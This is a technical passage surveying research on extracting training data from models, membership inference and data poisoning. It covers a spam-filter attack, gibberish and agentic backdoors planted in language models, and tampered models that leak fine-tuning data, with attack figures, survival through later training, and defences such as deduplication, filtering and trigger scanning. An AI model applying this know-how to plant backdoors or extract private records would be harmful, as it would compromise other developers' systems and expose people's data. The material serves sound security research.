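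A patient whose genes become known may not care which explanation is right. But model inversion is a weak substitute for hacking. The attacker must already know the patient's dose and personal details, and can then only guess one attribute. That guess is wrong at least 42% of the time, whereas someone who broke into the clinic's database could read the true value.

### Verbatim extraction and how to measure it

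In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They had the model generate 600,000 passages and ranked them by signs of memorisation, such as text that GPT-2 found much more predictable than a smaller model did. They checked 1,800 of the top candidates and confirmed 604 as verbatim training text, some of which contained people's names and contact details. The ranking was a form of membership inference, which an attacker needs to separate memorised text from the far larger amount that a model makes up.

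Later researchers have mostly started from the training data and measured how much of it a model will reproduce. The strictest common measure is discoverable extraction, the kind of test used on VaultGemma. The model receives the first 50 tokens of a passage and continues it, always choosing the most likely next token. The passage counts as extracted if the next 50 tokens match the original exactly.

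This measure allows only one attempt, whereas chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so that repeating a question can give a different answer. Researchers therefore also use (n, p)-discoverable extraction. A passage meets this definition if n attempts have at least a probability p of producing it at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, all n fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the requirement is

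1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p.

An attacker needs 230 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting a passage that the model produces 1% of the time. The one-attempt measure could easily miss such a passage, although 230 queries would cost the attacker little.

Hayes and colleagues used this measure to check whether texts that are easy to identify as members are also easy to extract. Of the 1,000 texts that scored highest in their membership attack on a 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. The easiest of these members to extract would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A membership attack can thus identify a training text that the model is extremely unlikely to output.

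Exact matching can also miss copies with small changes. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2 13B, whose developers released 939,000 examples used to teach it to follow instructions. The researchers gave the model only the markers that open a user's turn in a conversation and let it continue. Since these markers first appear in post-training, the model tended to write text similar to the post-training examples.

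Barbero and colleagues then looked for the real example closest to each output. One output reproduced a multiple-choice maths question with the same numbers, the same answer and nearly the same working, but different wrong options. Its similarity to the original was 0.70 when measured by counting character edits, well below the usual cut-off of 0.9, but 0.99 when measured by a model that compares meanings. They found at least ten times as much memorised data with the second method as by matching characters.

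The right score depends on what the attacker wants. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, however similar it looks, but a competitor can train on a reworded maths question just as well as on the original. Barbero and colleagues trained another model on their extracted examples, and it reached a meaningful part of the original model's performance. Their method depends on controlling the markers, which people can do with a downloaded model but normally can't with a closed one.

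### How size, repetition and fine-tuning affect memorisation

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), by Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, found that extraction works better on larger models, on passages that occur more often in the training data, and when the attacker supplies a longer opening from the passage. More recent experiments on membership inference show that the effect of model size depends on the amount of training data. When Hayes and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million texts, the larger ones were easier to attack. When they increased the data in proportion to model size, as developers commonly do, larger models were no longer consistently easier to attack. The AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with about a billion.

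Repetition has a clearer effect. Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers several times and found that the effect on the model grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. At a false positive rate of 1%, their attack identified 6% of papers the model was trained on once, 14% of those it was trained on twice, 41% at four copies and 79% at eight. These percentages are rough for the groups with several copies, which had only about 100 pairs each. Training on the same data more than once has a similar effect. Hayes and colleagues trained one model once on a full dataset and another twice on half of it. The AUC was 0.620 for the first and 0.744 for the second.

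A document's effect on a model also fades as training continues. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, documents used near the beginning of the run had lost at least 79% of their initial effect by the end. Later documents lost less but had a smaller effect to begin with, because developers make smaller adjustments to the weights as training goes on. These differences nearly cancelled out, so early and late documents were about equally detectable. The institute's standard post-training left 89% of the average effect in place.

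Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, poses a particular risk because companies often train on their own documents, with several passes through them. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned several models on 10,000 emails from Enron, the energy company whose staff emails are now a public dataset. They trained each model for five passes through the emails.

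Two of the models were diffusion language models. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, but a diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. An attacker can therefore give it the text on both sides of a gap. Wang and Asokan considered an attacker who has a copy of the emails with the personal details blacked out, perhaps because a court ordered its release, and asks the model to fill in the blanks.

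After fine-tuning, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B correctly filled in 40.5% of the missing email addresses, up from 1.4%, and 28.9% of the phone numbers, up from 0.3%. The low scores before fine-tuning show that the model could rarely guess the details from context.

Earlier research had suggested that diffusion models leak less than ordinary ones. Wang and Asokan found the same when they showed the models only the text before the gap. In that test, LLaDA-8B recovered 16.3% of the addresses, while LLaMA-2-7B, an ordinary model of similar size, recovered 35.9%. An attacker can also use the text after the gap against an ordinary model, by generating 16 candidates and keeping the one that makes the whole passage most probable. This raised LLaMA-2-7B's score to about 50%, so it still leaked more than LLaDA-8B.

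### Defences and what they cost

Removing duplicates from the training data is the easiest defence. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) that deduplication made models produce memorised text about a tenth as often, with the same or better accuracy. It doesn't protect a document that appears only once, and it can't help if the developer then trains on the cleaned data five times.

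Developers can also reduce overfitting, which they already have other reasons to do. Jebreel and Sánchez tested a combination of standard techniques, including altering the training images and randomly switching off parts of the model during training. They also tried starting from a model already trained on a large public collection of images. The table shows how many members the standard likelihood-ratio attack found at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with the threshold set in the attacker's favour.

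| Dataset | Training method | Accuracy on new data | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Less overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Less overfitting, pre-trained model | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Less overfitting | 68.2% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Less overfitting, pre-trained model | 83.6% | 2.4% |
| Shopping records | Original | 94.9% | 4.5% |
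| Shopping records | Less overfitting | 93.2% | 0.8% |

Accuracy fell by at most 1.7 percentage points, and it rose slightly for CIFAR-10 models. Starting from a pre-trained model improved both privacy and accuracy, but it protects only the data used in the final stage of training. The techniques don't guarantee privacy, and a better attack might identify more training-set members. On CIFAR-10, a variant of the same attack already identified 3.5% of members, compared with 2.7% for the standard version.

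Differentially private training does offer a guarantee, but usually with a greater loss of performance. Google's VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. In medicine, the loss could harm patients. Fredrikson and colleagues built differentially private versions of the warfarin model and ran simulated clinical trials with them. At ε = 1 or below, model inversion could no longer predict the genes accurately and did no better on training patients than on others. But at any ε up to 5, the noise made some recommended doses so poor that the risk of death, stroke or serious bleeding rose by as much as 26%, compared with using no model and giving every patient the same starting dose. Above 5, the doses were useful again, but the genes were no longer protected. These were the best methods available in 2014 for a small dataset, and newer methods may do better.

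Operators can instead leave the model unchanged and filter its output. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), by Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, describes a filter that blocks every exact copy of a training passage. The researchers got around it by asking the model for small changes of style, which produced close copies that the filter missed. Filtering text also does not protect against membership inference if the service still reveals the model's probabilities.

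Operators of diffusion models have another control, the number of steps the model takes to generate text. Wang and Asokan recovered fewer email addresses from LLaDA-8B when it filled in the blanks in fewer steps. Using fewer steps is also faster but can make the writing worse. An operator can lock such settings on its own service, but anyone who downloads the weights can choose the settings that leak most and leave out the filter.

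### Recovering some records and copying a chosen file

In these experiments, an attacker has less control over what they recover than an intruder who can open a particular employee's mailbox and copy it. Barbero and colleagues' method recovers whatever examples the model happens to generate, and the attacker cannot request a particular one. Wang and Asokan's attacker can choose a target, but must already have nearly all of the email that contains the missing address.

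Results are much poorer when the model is given less of the email. When Wang and Asokan gave LLaDA-8B 25 tokens from each end of a 100-token passage, it recovered 6.3% of the email addresses in the missing middle. Only 28% of the addresses it produced were among those they were looking for. On passages from a general text collection, it reproduced the whole missing middle exactly in 0.4% of cases, even after five passes over them in fine-tuning.

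The researchers could tell the real addresses from the invented ones because they had the training data. An outsider would have to check each address some other way, such as by emailing it, and many private facts are harder to check. Someone collecting addresses to sell to spammers could tolerate missing records and many wrong ones, but someone who needs the exact terms of a rival's contract would still have to break in.

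## Laboratory experiments on disabling a model through its training data

Poisoning can make a model fail on ordinary inputs, or only on inputs that contain a trigger. With a backdoor, the harm to legitimate users depends on how often the trigger turns up in what they send:

share of legitimate requests that the backdoor spoils = share that contain the trigger × how often the trigger works.

If the trigger is a string that nobody types by accident, almost no ordinary inputs will contain it, and an attacker who types it spoils only their own answer. To affect other users, the attacker has to get the trigger into their inputs, perhaps through a web page that the model reads for them. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) that publishers might put the trigger in their own articles to keep models from using them.

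"Shutdown" is therefore a fair word for poisoning that makes a model useless to everyone. It fits a backdoor only if the trigger is common in inputs from the people the attacker wants to cut off. Experiments on making a model useless to everyone are uncommon. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, describes such attacks as "quite rare" and gives an attack on a spam filter as its example.

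### How attack emails disable a spam filter

Many spam filters calculate from past mail which words are typical of spam. In 2004 three researchers at Dalhousie University added common English words to the spam in a filter's training and test data. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports that the filter's precision, the share of messages labelled as spam that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

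*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) went further and made a filter useless. The filter was SpamBayes, which had more than 700,000 downloads. Nelson and colleagues imagined an organisation that filters all its incoming mail with SpamBayes and retrains it regularly on that mail, perhaps every week. The attacker only has to send emails, which really are spam and enter the training data correctly labelled.

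SpamBayes gives each word a score,

score = s / (s + h),

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. A score near 1 points to spam. The program adjusts the scores of words it has rarely met, then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most telling words in a new message. A combined score of up to 0.15 means legitimate mail and one above 0.9 means spam. The program labels anything in between "unsure".

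Each attack email contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. Suppose the training data hold 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and the word "quarterly" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its spam score is 0.09. After 101 attack emails that include it, the word appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.68. A common word that appears in 200 spam messages and 2,000 legitimate ones moves only from 0.09 to 0.13. The attack therefore harms the filter mainly by raising the scores of less common words. That may be why a list of 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups did more harm than an English dictionary, which lacks slang and common misspellings.

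With the Usenet list, adding 101 attack emails to 10,000 messages made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Half of the mail was legitimate, so about 18% of all messages were affected. By comparison, Kearns and Li proved that an error of only about 1% is unavoidable when 1% of examples are malicious. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter on. The program keeps running until its owner gives up and switches it off, which lets the spam through.

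However, the 1% figure counts messages, and the attack emails were very long. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. At 1%, it would have contained roughly three times as many, so most of the text in the training data came from the attacker.

An attacker with a narrower aim needs less text. Nelson and colleagues describe a contractor who tries to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid by sending spam full of words the bid is likely to contain. They tested this with 300 attack emails on an inbox of 5,000 messages. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the 20 targets. The attack resembles a backdoor, except that the attacker never has to present a trigger, because the rival's email already contains the words.

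### Gibberish from 250 documents

Controlling 1% of a large language model's training data is much harder. Even 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1% as their standard poisoning rate when they trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One of their attacks, which they call denial of service, makes the model write gibberish when the prompt contains the trigger. It worked on up to 100% of such prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were no more likely than clean models to write gibberish.

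The usual measure of gibberish is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. If the model gave the text's n tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Zhang and colleagues counted any text with a perplexity above 100 as gibberish. A text in which every token has a probability of 1% has a perplexity of 100.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the training data or only a certain number of documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, which made eight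 combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they trained every version three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with an extract from an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, Souly and colleagues had it continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

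The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the smallest model. The larger model had over 20 times as much clean data, but the extra data made no visible difference to the effect of the poison.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. Another likely reason is that the clean data contain nothing that counteracts the poison. In the spam filter, every legitimate email containing "quarterly" brings the word's score back down. If a trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, adding more clean text doesn't have this effect. If this is right, the result applies to backdoors but is little guide to whether an attacker could ruin a model for everyone, since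 poison aimed at ordinary inputs has to outweigh ordinary examples.

Smaller experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed is also roughly fixed for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia 6.9B, an open model, with poisoned examples that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, even though their share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The team also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones were needed.

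Producing gibberish is one of the easier and less harmful behaviours to plant. The largest model in these tests was also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it is an extrapolation to assume that the number stays constant for them.

### Whether the poison survives later training

A backdoor planted in pre-training also has to survive post-training. Post-training usually involves fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training on comparisons between answers, and often reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks correctly.

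Souly and colleagues found that the German backdoor in Pythia weakened slowly when they continued pre-training on clean text. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they could not explain the pattern. When they then fine-tuned the model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But this training directly opposed the behaviour they had planted, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't target it so precisely. The researchers did not test this training on the gibberish backdoor.

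Zhang and colleagues tested a gibberish backdoor, which survived both fine-tuning and preference training when the poison made up only 0.001% of the tokens. That was a million tokens in their dataset, over twice as many as in Souly's 250 documents. Their backdoor meant to make the model obey harmful requests did not measurably survive, even at 0.1%.

Poison that works without a trigger may also fade after clean fine-tuning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on text that praised one company over a competitor. At a dose of 0.1%, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The larger models in this experiment kept less of the bias than the smaller ones.

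*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough test of whether a backdoor survives later training. Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in turn, all on clean data, to make each model an agent that carries out requests by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it.

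The experiments compared two triggers and two styles of poisoned document. One trigger was a rare string of punctuation, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would come up naturally on Anthropic's machines. Some of the poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an agent obeys the trigger. Others stated the rule in passing, in the form of a manual page or a note on a software change.

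The stated rule worked far better than imitated conversations. With the stated rule and the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With imitated conversations, the rate was 3.2% by the end. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training teaches an agent new ways of responding but doesn't correct what it has absorbed as fact.

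The 92.7% figure is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 tries succeeded. The success rate on a single try was 50.9%. With the rare string, the attack succeeded on 10.5% of prompts in 32 tries and 1.8% on a single try. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance, 32 tries would succeed on about 44% of prompts, so the successes must be concentrated on a few susceptible prompts. The backdoor was also stronger in larger models. With the file-path trigger, the 32-try rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one, although separate runs of the middle one ranged from 24% to 84%.

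An attacker who uses this kind of backdoor to run a script on someone else's machine has broken into it, so poisoning here does much more than make a model unusable. The file-path trigger also shows how a backdoor could disable a model for one organisation. If a gibberish backdoor were triggered by something that appears in most of a company's requests, the model would be useless to that company but work normally for everyone else. None of these studies tested that combination.

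Some backdoors are less durable. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning worked more than 90% of the time until clean preference training disabled it.

### How far a fixed number of documents goes

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses of the stated-rule documents. The table shows the share of prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries. Each result comes from a single run, except the 92.7%, which is an average of three runs. A dash means they did not run that combination.

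| Trigger | Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents | 500,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% | – |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0% | – | 20.8% | – |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 100 billion | – | 1.4% | 0.8% | 20.0% |
| File path | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0% | 0% | – | – |
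| File path | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| File path | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0% | – | – | 92.7% |

In the agent experiment, 250 documents had no effect, although that number worked at every model size for Souly and colleagues. The two experiments planted different behaviours, but they also used different amounts of poisoned text. The documents in the agent experiment averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained only 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used. The test with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, was closer in volume and produced at most a trace of the backdoor. The 1.4% for the largest model corresponds to a success rate of 0.07% on a single try.

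The number of documents doesn't predict the results consistently either. With the rare string and 50,000 documents, the attack succeeded on 20.8% of prompts for the middle model and on less than 1% for the other two. Single runs vary a lot, so the middle model's result may be due to chance. Still, these results don't show the steady threshold that Souly and colleagues found.

Together, the two studies suggest that a small, fixed number of documents can plant a simple reaction in a freshly pre-trained model. They don't establish that the same number is enough for a complicated action, or for any behavior that has to survive all the later stages of training. The obvious missing experiment is to put a model through those stages after pre-training it on data that includes 250 gibberish documents.

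### Keeping the poison out

Nelson and colleagues achieved the best detection rate in these studies, on the smallest problem. They tested each email five times by training SpamBayes on 20 sample messages with and without it, then counting the filter's errors on 50 other messages. On average, adding an attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8, while adding an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught all of these attack emails and flagged none of the 120 ordinary ones. The method failed against the attack on a rival's bid because the damage from those emails appears only when the bid arrives.

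Their other defence adjusted the thresholds for "spam" and "unsure" to suit the poisoned scores. The filter then never labelled legitimate mail as spam, but it was of little use because it labelled almost all spam "unsure". *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) had more success with a similar filter that could divide spam into two groups. Nearly all the attack emails ended up in one group, and the other still represented real spam well.

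Testing documents one by one is out of the question for a language model, because every test requires training. Developers instead filter web text by cheap general rules. Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison would pass if an attacker posted it in the comment sections of web pages. They simulated this on stored copies of real pages, with short questions and answers as the poison and the published filters of an open dataset called Dolma 3:

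1. 3.4% of pages had comments.
2. The program that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
3. 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters for format, language and quality.

Multiplied together, these give 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, some 6,500 of which would have comments. Automated posting could do this. But the planted comments averaged under 40 words, far shorter than Souly's documents, so 250 comments might not be enough.

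The filters weren't really detecting the poison, since pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than the poisoned ones. About 71% of the pages with planted comments failed at the first stage, on simple rules about things like length and repetition.

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this to pages that had passed the filters, only 1.2% of the gibberish poison survived, but claims in fluent prose survived 65.3% of the time. If a developer rewrote everything, an attacker using gibberish would need about 16 million pages instead of 190,000. The rules in Hu's poisoned documents were also in fluent prose, and Hu and colleagues expect ordinary filters to have trouble with them.

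Checking where text comes from might work better. Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and flagging text that appeared between two visits by a crawler. They didn't measure how well these methods work.

### Searching a finished model for a trigger

A developer can also look for a backdoor after training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, describes a scanner called BAIT that tries to reconstruct the trigger and the response. Across a collection of language models, about half of them poisoned, BAIT reached an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for competing methods and 0.5 for guessing. However, the poisoned models all responded to their triggers with a fixed sentence. A gibberish backdoor produces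 different nonsense each time, so such a scanner may have no fixed response to reconstruct.

Another scanner, Trigger-in-the-Haystack, relies on memorisation, the same weakness that lets attackers extract training data. It has the suspect model generate text freely, since the output may include some of the poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. A backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase should be easier to find this way, since the model could have memorised the phrase.

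### Retraining and the length of the damage

If a search finds a backdoor, the thorough remedy is to remove the poison and train again. Hu and colleagues needed 4.5 days on 16 high-end processors to pre-train their 4-billion-parameter model, and about 17 hours on fewer processors for all the later stages. A developer who finds poison in the fine-tuning data can therefore restart from the clean pre-trained model and lose less than a day, but poison in the pre-training data means repeating all the training. If the computing required grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, pre-training Souly's largest model would take about eight times as much as Hu's, or some 600 processor-days. Retraining helps only if the developer has found the poisoned documents, because otherwise they would go back into the training data.

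The damage from a flood of traffic ends soon after the flood does (21 seconds after, in the earlier example of a one-minute overload), but the damage from poisoning lasts without further effort from the attacker. An organisation that retrains SpamBayes every week on all its past mail would get the same broken filter every week until somebody removed the attack emails.

The operator may still be able to restore service quickly. An organisation that kept last month's filter can reinstall it in minutes and clean up the training data later. A language model's operator can do the same if an earlier version is free of the poison, but an attacker whose documents have been on the web for years may have poisoned several versions.

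A backdoor can last even longer because it does no visible damage until someone presents the trigger. The poisoned agents performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so routine testing would give the developer no reason to retrain. If the trigger is a rare string, the attacker can also choose when to use it, which restores some of the control over timing that a flood offers. But an operator that identifies the string can block inputs containing it without retraining. If the trigger is a customer's name in a file path, blocking every path that contains the name would also stop that customer's legitimate work.

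## Laboratory experiments on poisoning a model to make it leak

An attacker who can add to a training set but can't read it may be able to poison it so that the model reveals more about other people's records, and then recover those records by querying the model. An attacker can also publish a tampered model and wait for someone else to train it on private data.

### How mislabelled copies expose a record

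Suppose an attacker has a photograph of a ship and wants to know whether it was in a model's training data. The attacker needs the photograph's presence in the data to change the model's output as much as possible. Adding many correctly labelled copies would make its presence harder to detect, because the model would then classify the photograph confidently whether or not the original was there.

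*Truth Serum* first shows this with a very simple classifier, which labels a picture by a vote among the most similar training pictures. Suppose five pictures vote, and the attacker wants to know whether a certain picture labelled "ship" was in the training data. The attacker adds two exact copies labelled "ship", two labelled "truck" and a slightly altered copy labelled "truck", then queries the classifier once with the picture. If the original was in the data, the five closest pictures are the original and the four exact copies, so "ship" wins 3 to 2. If it wasn't, the altered copy gets the fifth vote and "truck" wins 3 to 2.

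Copies of a picture mislabelled as a truck teach a neural network that the picture shows a truck, so one correctly labelled original stands out as an exception. In one experiment, a model was at least 99.98% confident that a picture showed a ship, whether or not it had trained on that picture. After the researchers added 16 mislabelled copies, its confidence that the picture showed a ship was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the original was in the training data and at most 2.4% if it wasn't. A confidence above 2.4% therefore revealed that the model had trained on the original.

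On CIFAR-10, adding eight mislabelled copies of each target image, or about 0.03% of the training set, raised the share of training-set members that the likelihood-ratio attack identified from 7% to 59%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Poisoning had the largest effect on the images that had been hardest to identify. For the hardest 5%, four copies raised the share from 0.1% to 43%. Poisoning also made shadow models almost unnecessary, which removes most of the computation the attack requires.

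The researchers also hid random six-digit numbers in the training text of small versions of GPT-2. They ranked all million possible numbers by how much higher a probability the target model gave each one than shadow models did. Without poisoning, the right number had a median rank of 9,018. The median fell to 230 when the attacker could choose an unusual passage to come before the secret and add 64 copies of that passage followed by filler. When ordinary text came before the secret, adding the filler copies alone reduced the number of guesses by a factor of only about 3.5. An attacker also needs a way to check guesses, and a bank's website would lock the account long before 230 attempts.

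Later attackers needed to know less about the surrounding text. In *Teach LLMs to Phish* (2024), Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues inserted a few dozen harmless-looking sentences based on a vague idea of how the private data were laid out. They extracted secrets such as credit card numbers more than 10% of the time, and in some cases 50%. *Combing for Credentials* (2022) applied a similar idea to a model that suggests replies to messages. The poison paired messages with replies full of dummy passwords, to make the model answer a matching query with other users' real passwords.

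### Tampering with the model before the victim trains it

Companies often download a published model and fine-tune it on their own data. They usually choose that data carefully, so an outsider has little chance of slipping in mislabelled records. The outsider may find it easier to offer them a tampered model.

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, trained a language model to memorise records that an attacker wanted to check for in a victim's data. When the victim fine-tunes this model, it learns the records in the victim's data better and gradually forgets the others, so its loss is lower on the records the victim used. In a test with personal details, the share of these records identified at a 1% false positive rate rose from 4.9% to 87.4%. The model had only 125 million parameters, and the fine-tuning data contained each record ten times, which made the task easier.

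Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors* (a different paper with the same main title), recovered records the attacker didn't have. They built "data traps" from single units of a neural network, each of which multiplies every input value by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and stays inactive if the total is negative. When a training example activates the unit, each weight changes by the matching input value times the change in the constant, so dividing the weight changes by the change in the constant gives back the input. They set up each trap so that the first example to activate it would also switch it off, which protected the captured record from thousands of later training steps.

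Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of recognisable images and nearly complete sentences this way, but the attacker has to read them out of the fine-tuned weights, which the victim may keep secret. When they could only query a tampered model, they achieved perfect membership inference but could reconstruct training images only from a small, simple network.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, extracted text from larger models using queries alone. They trained a model to respond to a special instruction by repeating user requests from its training data. After a victim fine-tuned the model on 5,000 new examples, the same instruction made it repeat requests from those examples. The attack recovered up to 76.3% of the new requests word for word, and up to 94.9% when the attacker knew which words they began with. On a 7-billion-parameter model,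 the attack recovered 39.6% of the requests, compared with 9.1% from an untampered version.

This attack needs many queries. Zhang and colleagues sampled 2,000 outputs for each of at least 50 opening words. It also relies on a default setting in popular fine-tuning software that trains the model to predict users' requests as well as the answers. Training on the answers alone should remove much of what the attacker hopes to recover.

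A tampered model can expose private data through merging as well as fine-tuning. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) describes one that leaks other models' data after a victim merges it with them.

### Isolating a secret the attacker has never seen

Al Mamun and colleagues considered an attacker who knows what a record looks like but not the secret in it. The attacker might know, for instance, that a form gives Alice's Social Security number after a standard phrase. The attack depends on the ratio

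r = loss on the true number / average loss on similar wrong numbers.

A model's loss on a number is low when it gives that number a high probability. The victim's own training lowers the loss on the true number, which the attacker can't do without knowing the number. The attacker instead raises the loss on wrong numbers, or decoys, so that the true number is the only one in its neighbourhood with a low loss. The ratio r is the loss on the true number divided by the loss on a typical decoy, and it was between about 0.01 and 0.06 in successful attacks. If r is 0.05 and the model gives the true number a probability of 45%, a typical decoy has a probability of about one in nine million.

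In *Forget to Flourish*, Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2024) tampered with models by raising the loss on altered versions of private texts. Given the first fifth of each text, they extracted 32 of 500 passages containing personal data from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 8 from a model they had not tampered with.

Doing this with data alone is hard because training on a decoy normally lowers its loss. Al Mamun and colleagues put a short, specially computed string before each decoy. Training the model to predict the decoy after that string shifts its weights in roughly the direction that makes the decoy less likely without the string. To compute the string, the attacker needs a stand-in model with the same architecture as the victim's.

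The researchers targeted 100 secrets at a time, with 100 poisoned examples for each, in language models of 82 million to 13 billion parameters. In their headline results, language models leaked up to 86% of secrets and vision-language models, which process images as well as text, leaked up to 83%, though some of the detailed results are higher. The table shows the share of secrets to which a model gave a probability above 50% after data-only poisoning. At exactly 50%, two attempts would have a 75% chance of recovering a secret.

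| Model | Parameters | Secrets with a probability above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 82 million | 54% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 98% |
| InstructBLIP (images and text) | 4 billion | 83% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (images and text) | 7 billion | 90% |

Without poisoning, at most 1% of secrets in the language models reached this level. But the amount of poison has to be about right, and a real attacker couldn't adjust it after seeing the result. In a test on one secret, 100 poisoned examples raised its probability from 0.3% to 44%, but 50 raised it to only 9%, and 500 or more also worked less well than 100.

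The training conditions also favoured memorisation, since every model went through the data 20 times, while Rashid and colleagues used at most five passes. When Rashid's team fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, as Al Mamun and colleagues did with the Llama models, it extracted 5 of the 500 personal passages.

### Whether the attack defeats differential privacy

Poisoned records don't weaken the guarantee of differential privacy, so training with differential privacy should limit these attacks. Al Mamun and colleagues found that it stopped the model from writing out the secret. But they reported a second technique that still recovers the secret, by calculating 1/r − 1 for each candidate number and choosing the one with the highest score.

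The test covered one secret in GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. The attacker changed the training program itself, which is a stronger form of poisoning than changing only the data. The table shows the results with increasingly weak privacy protection.

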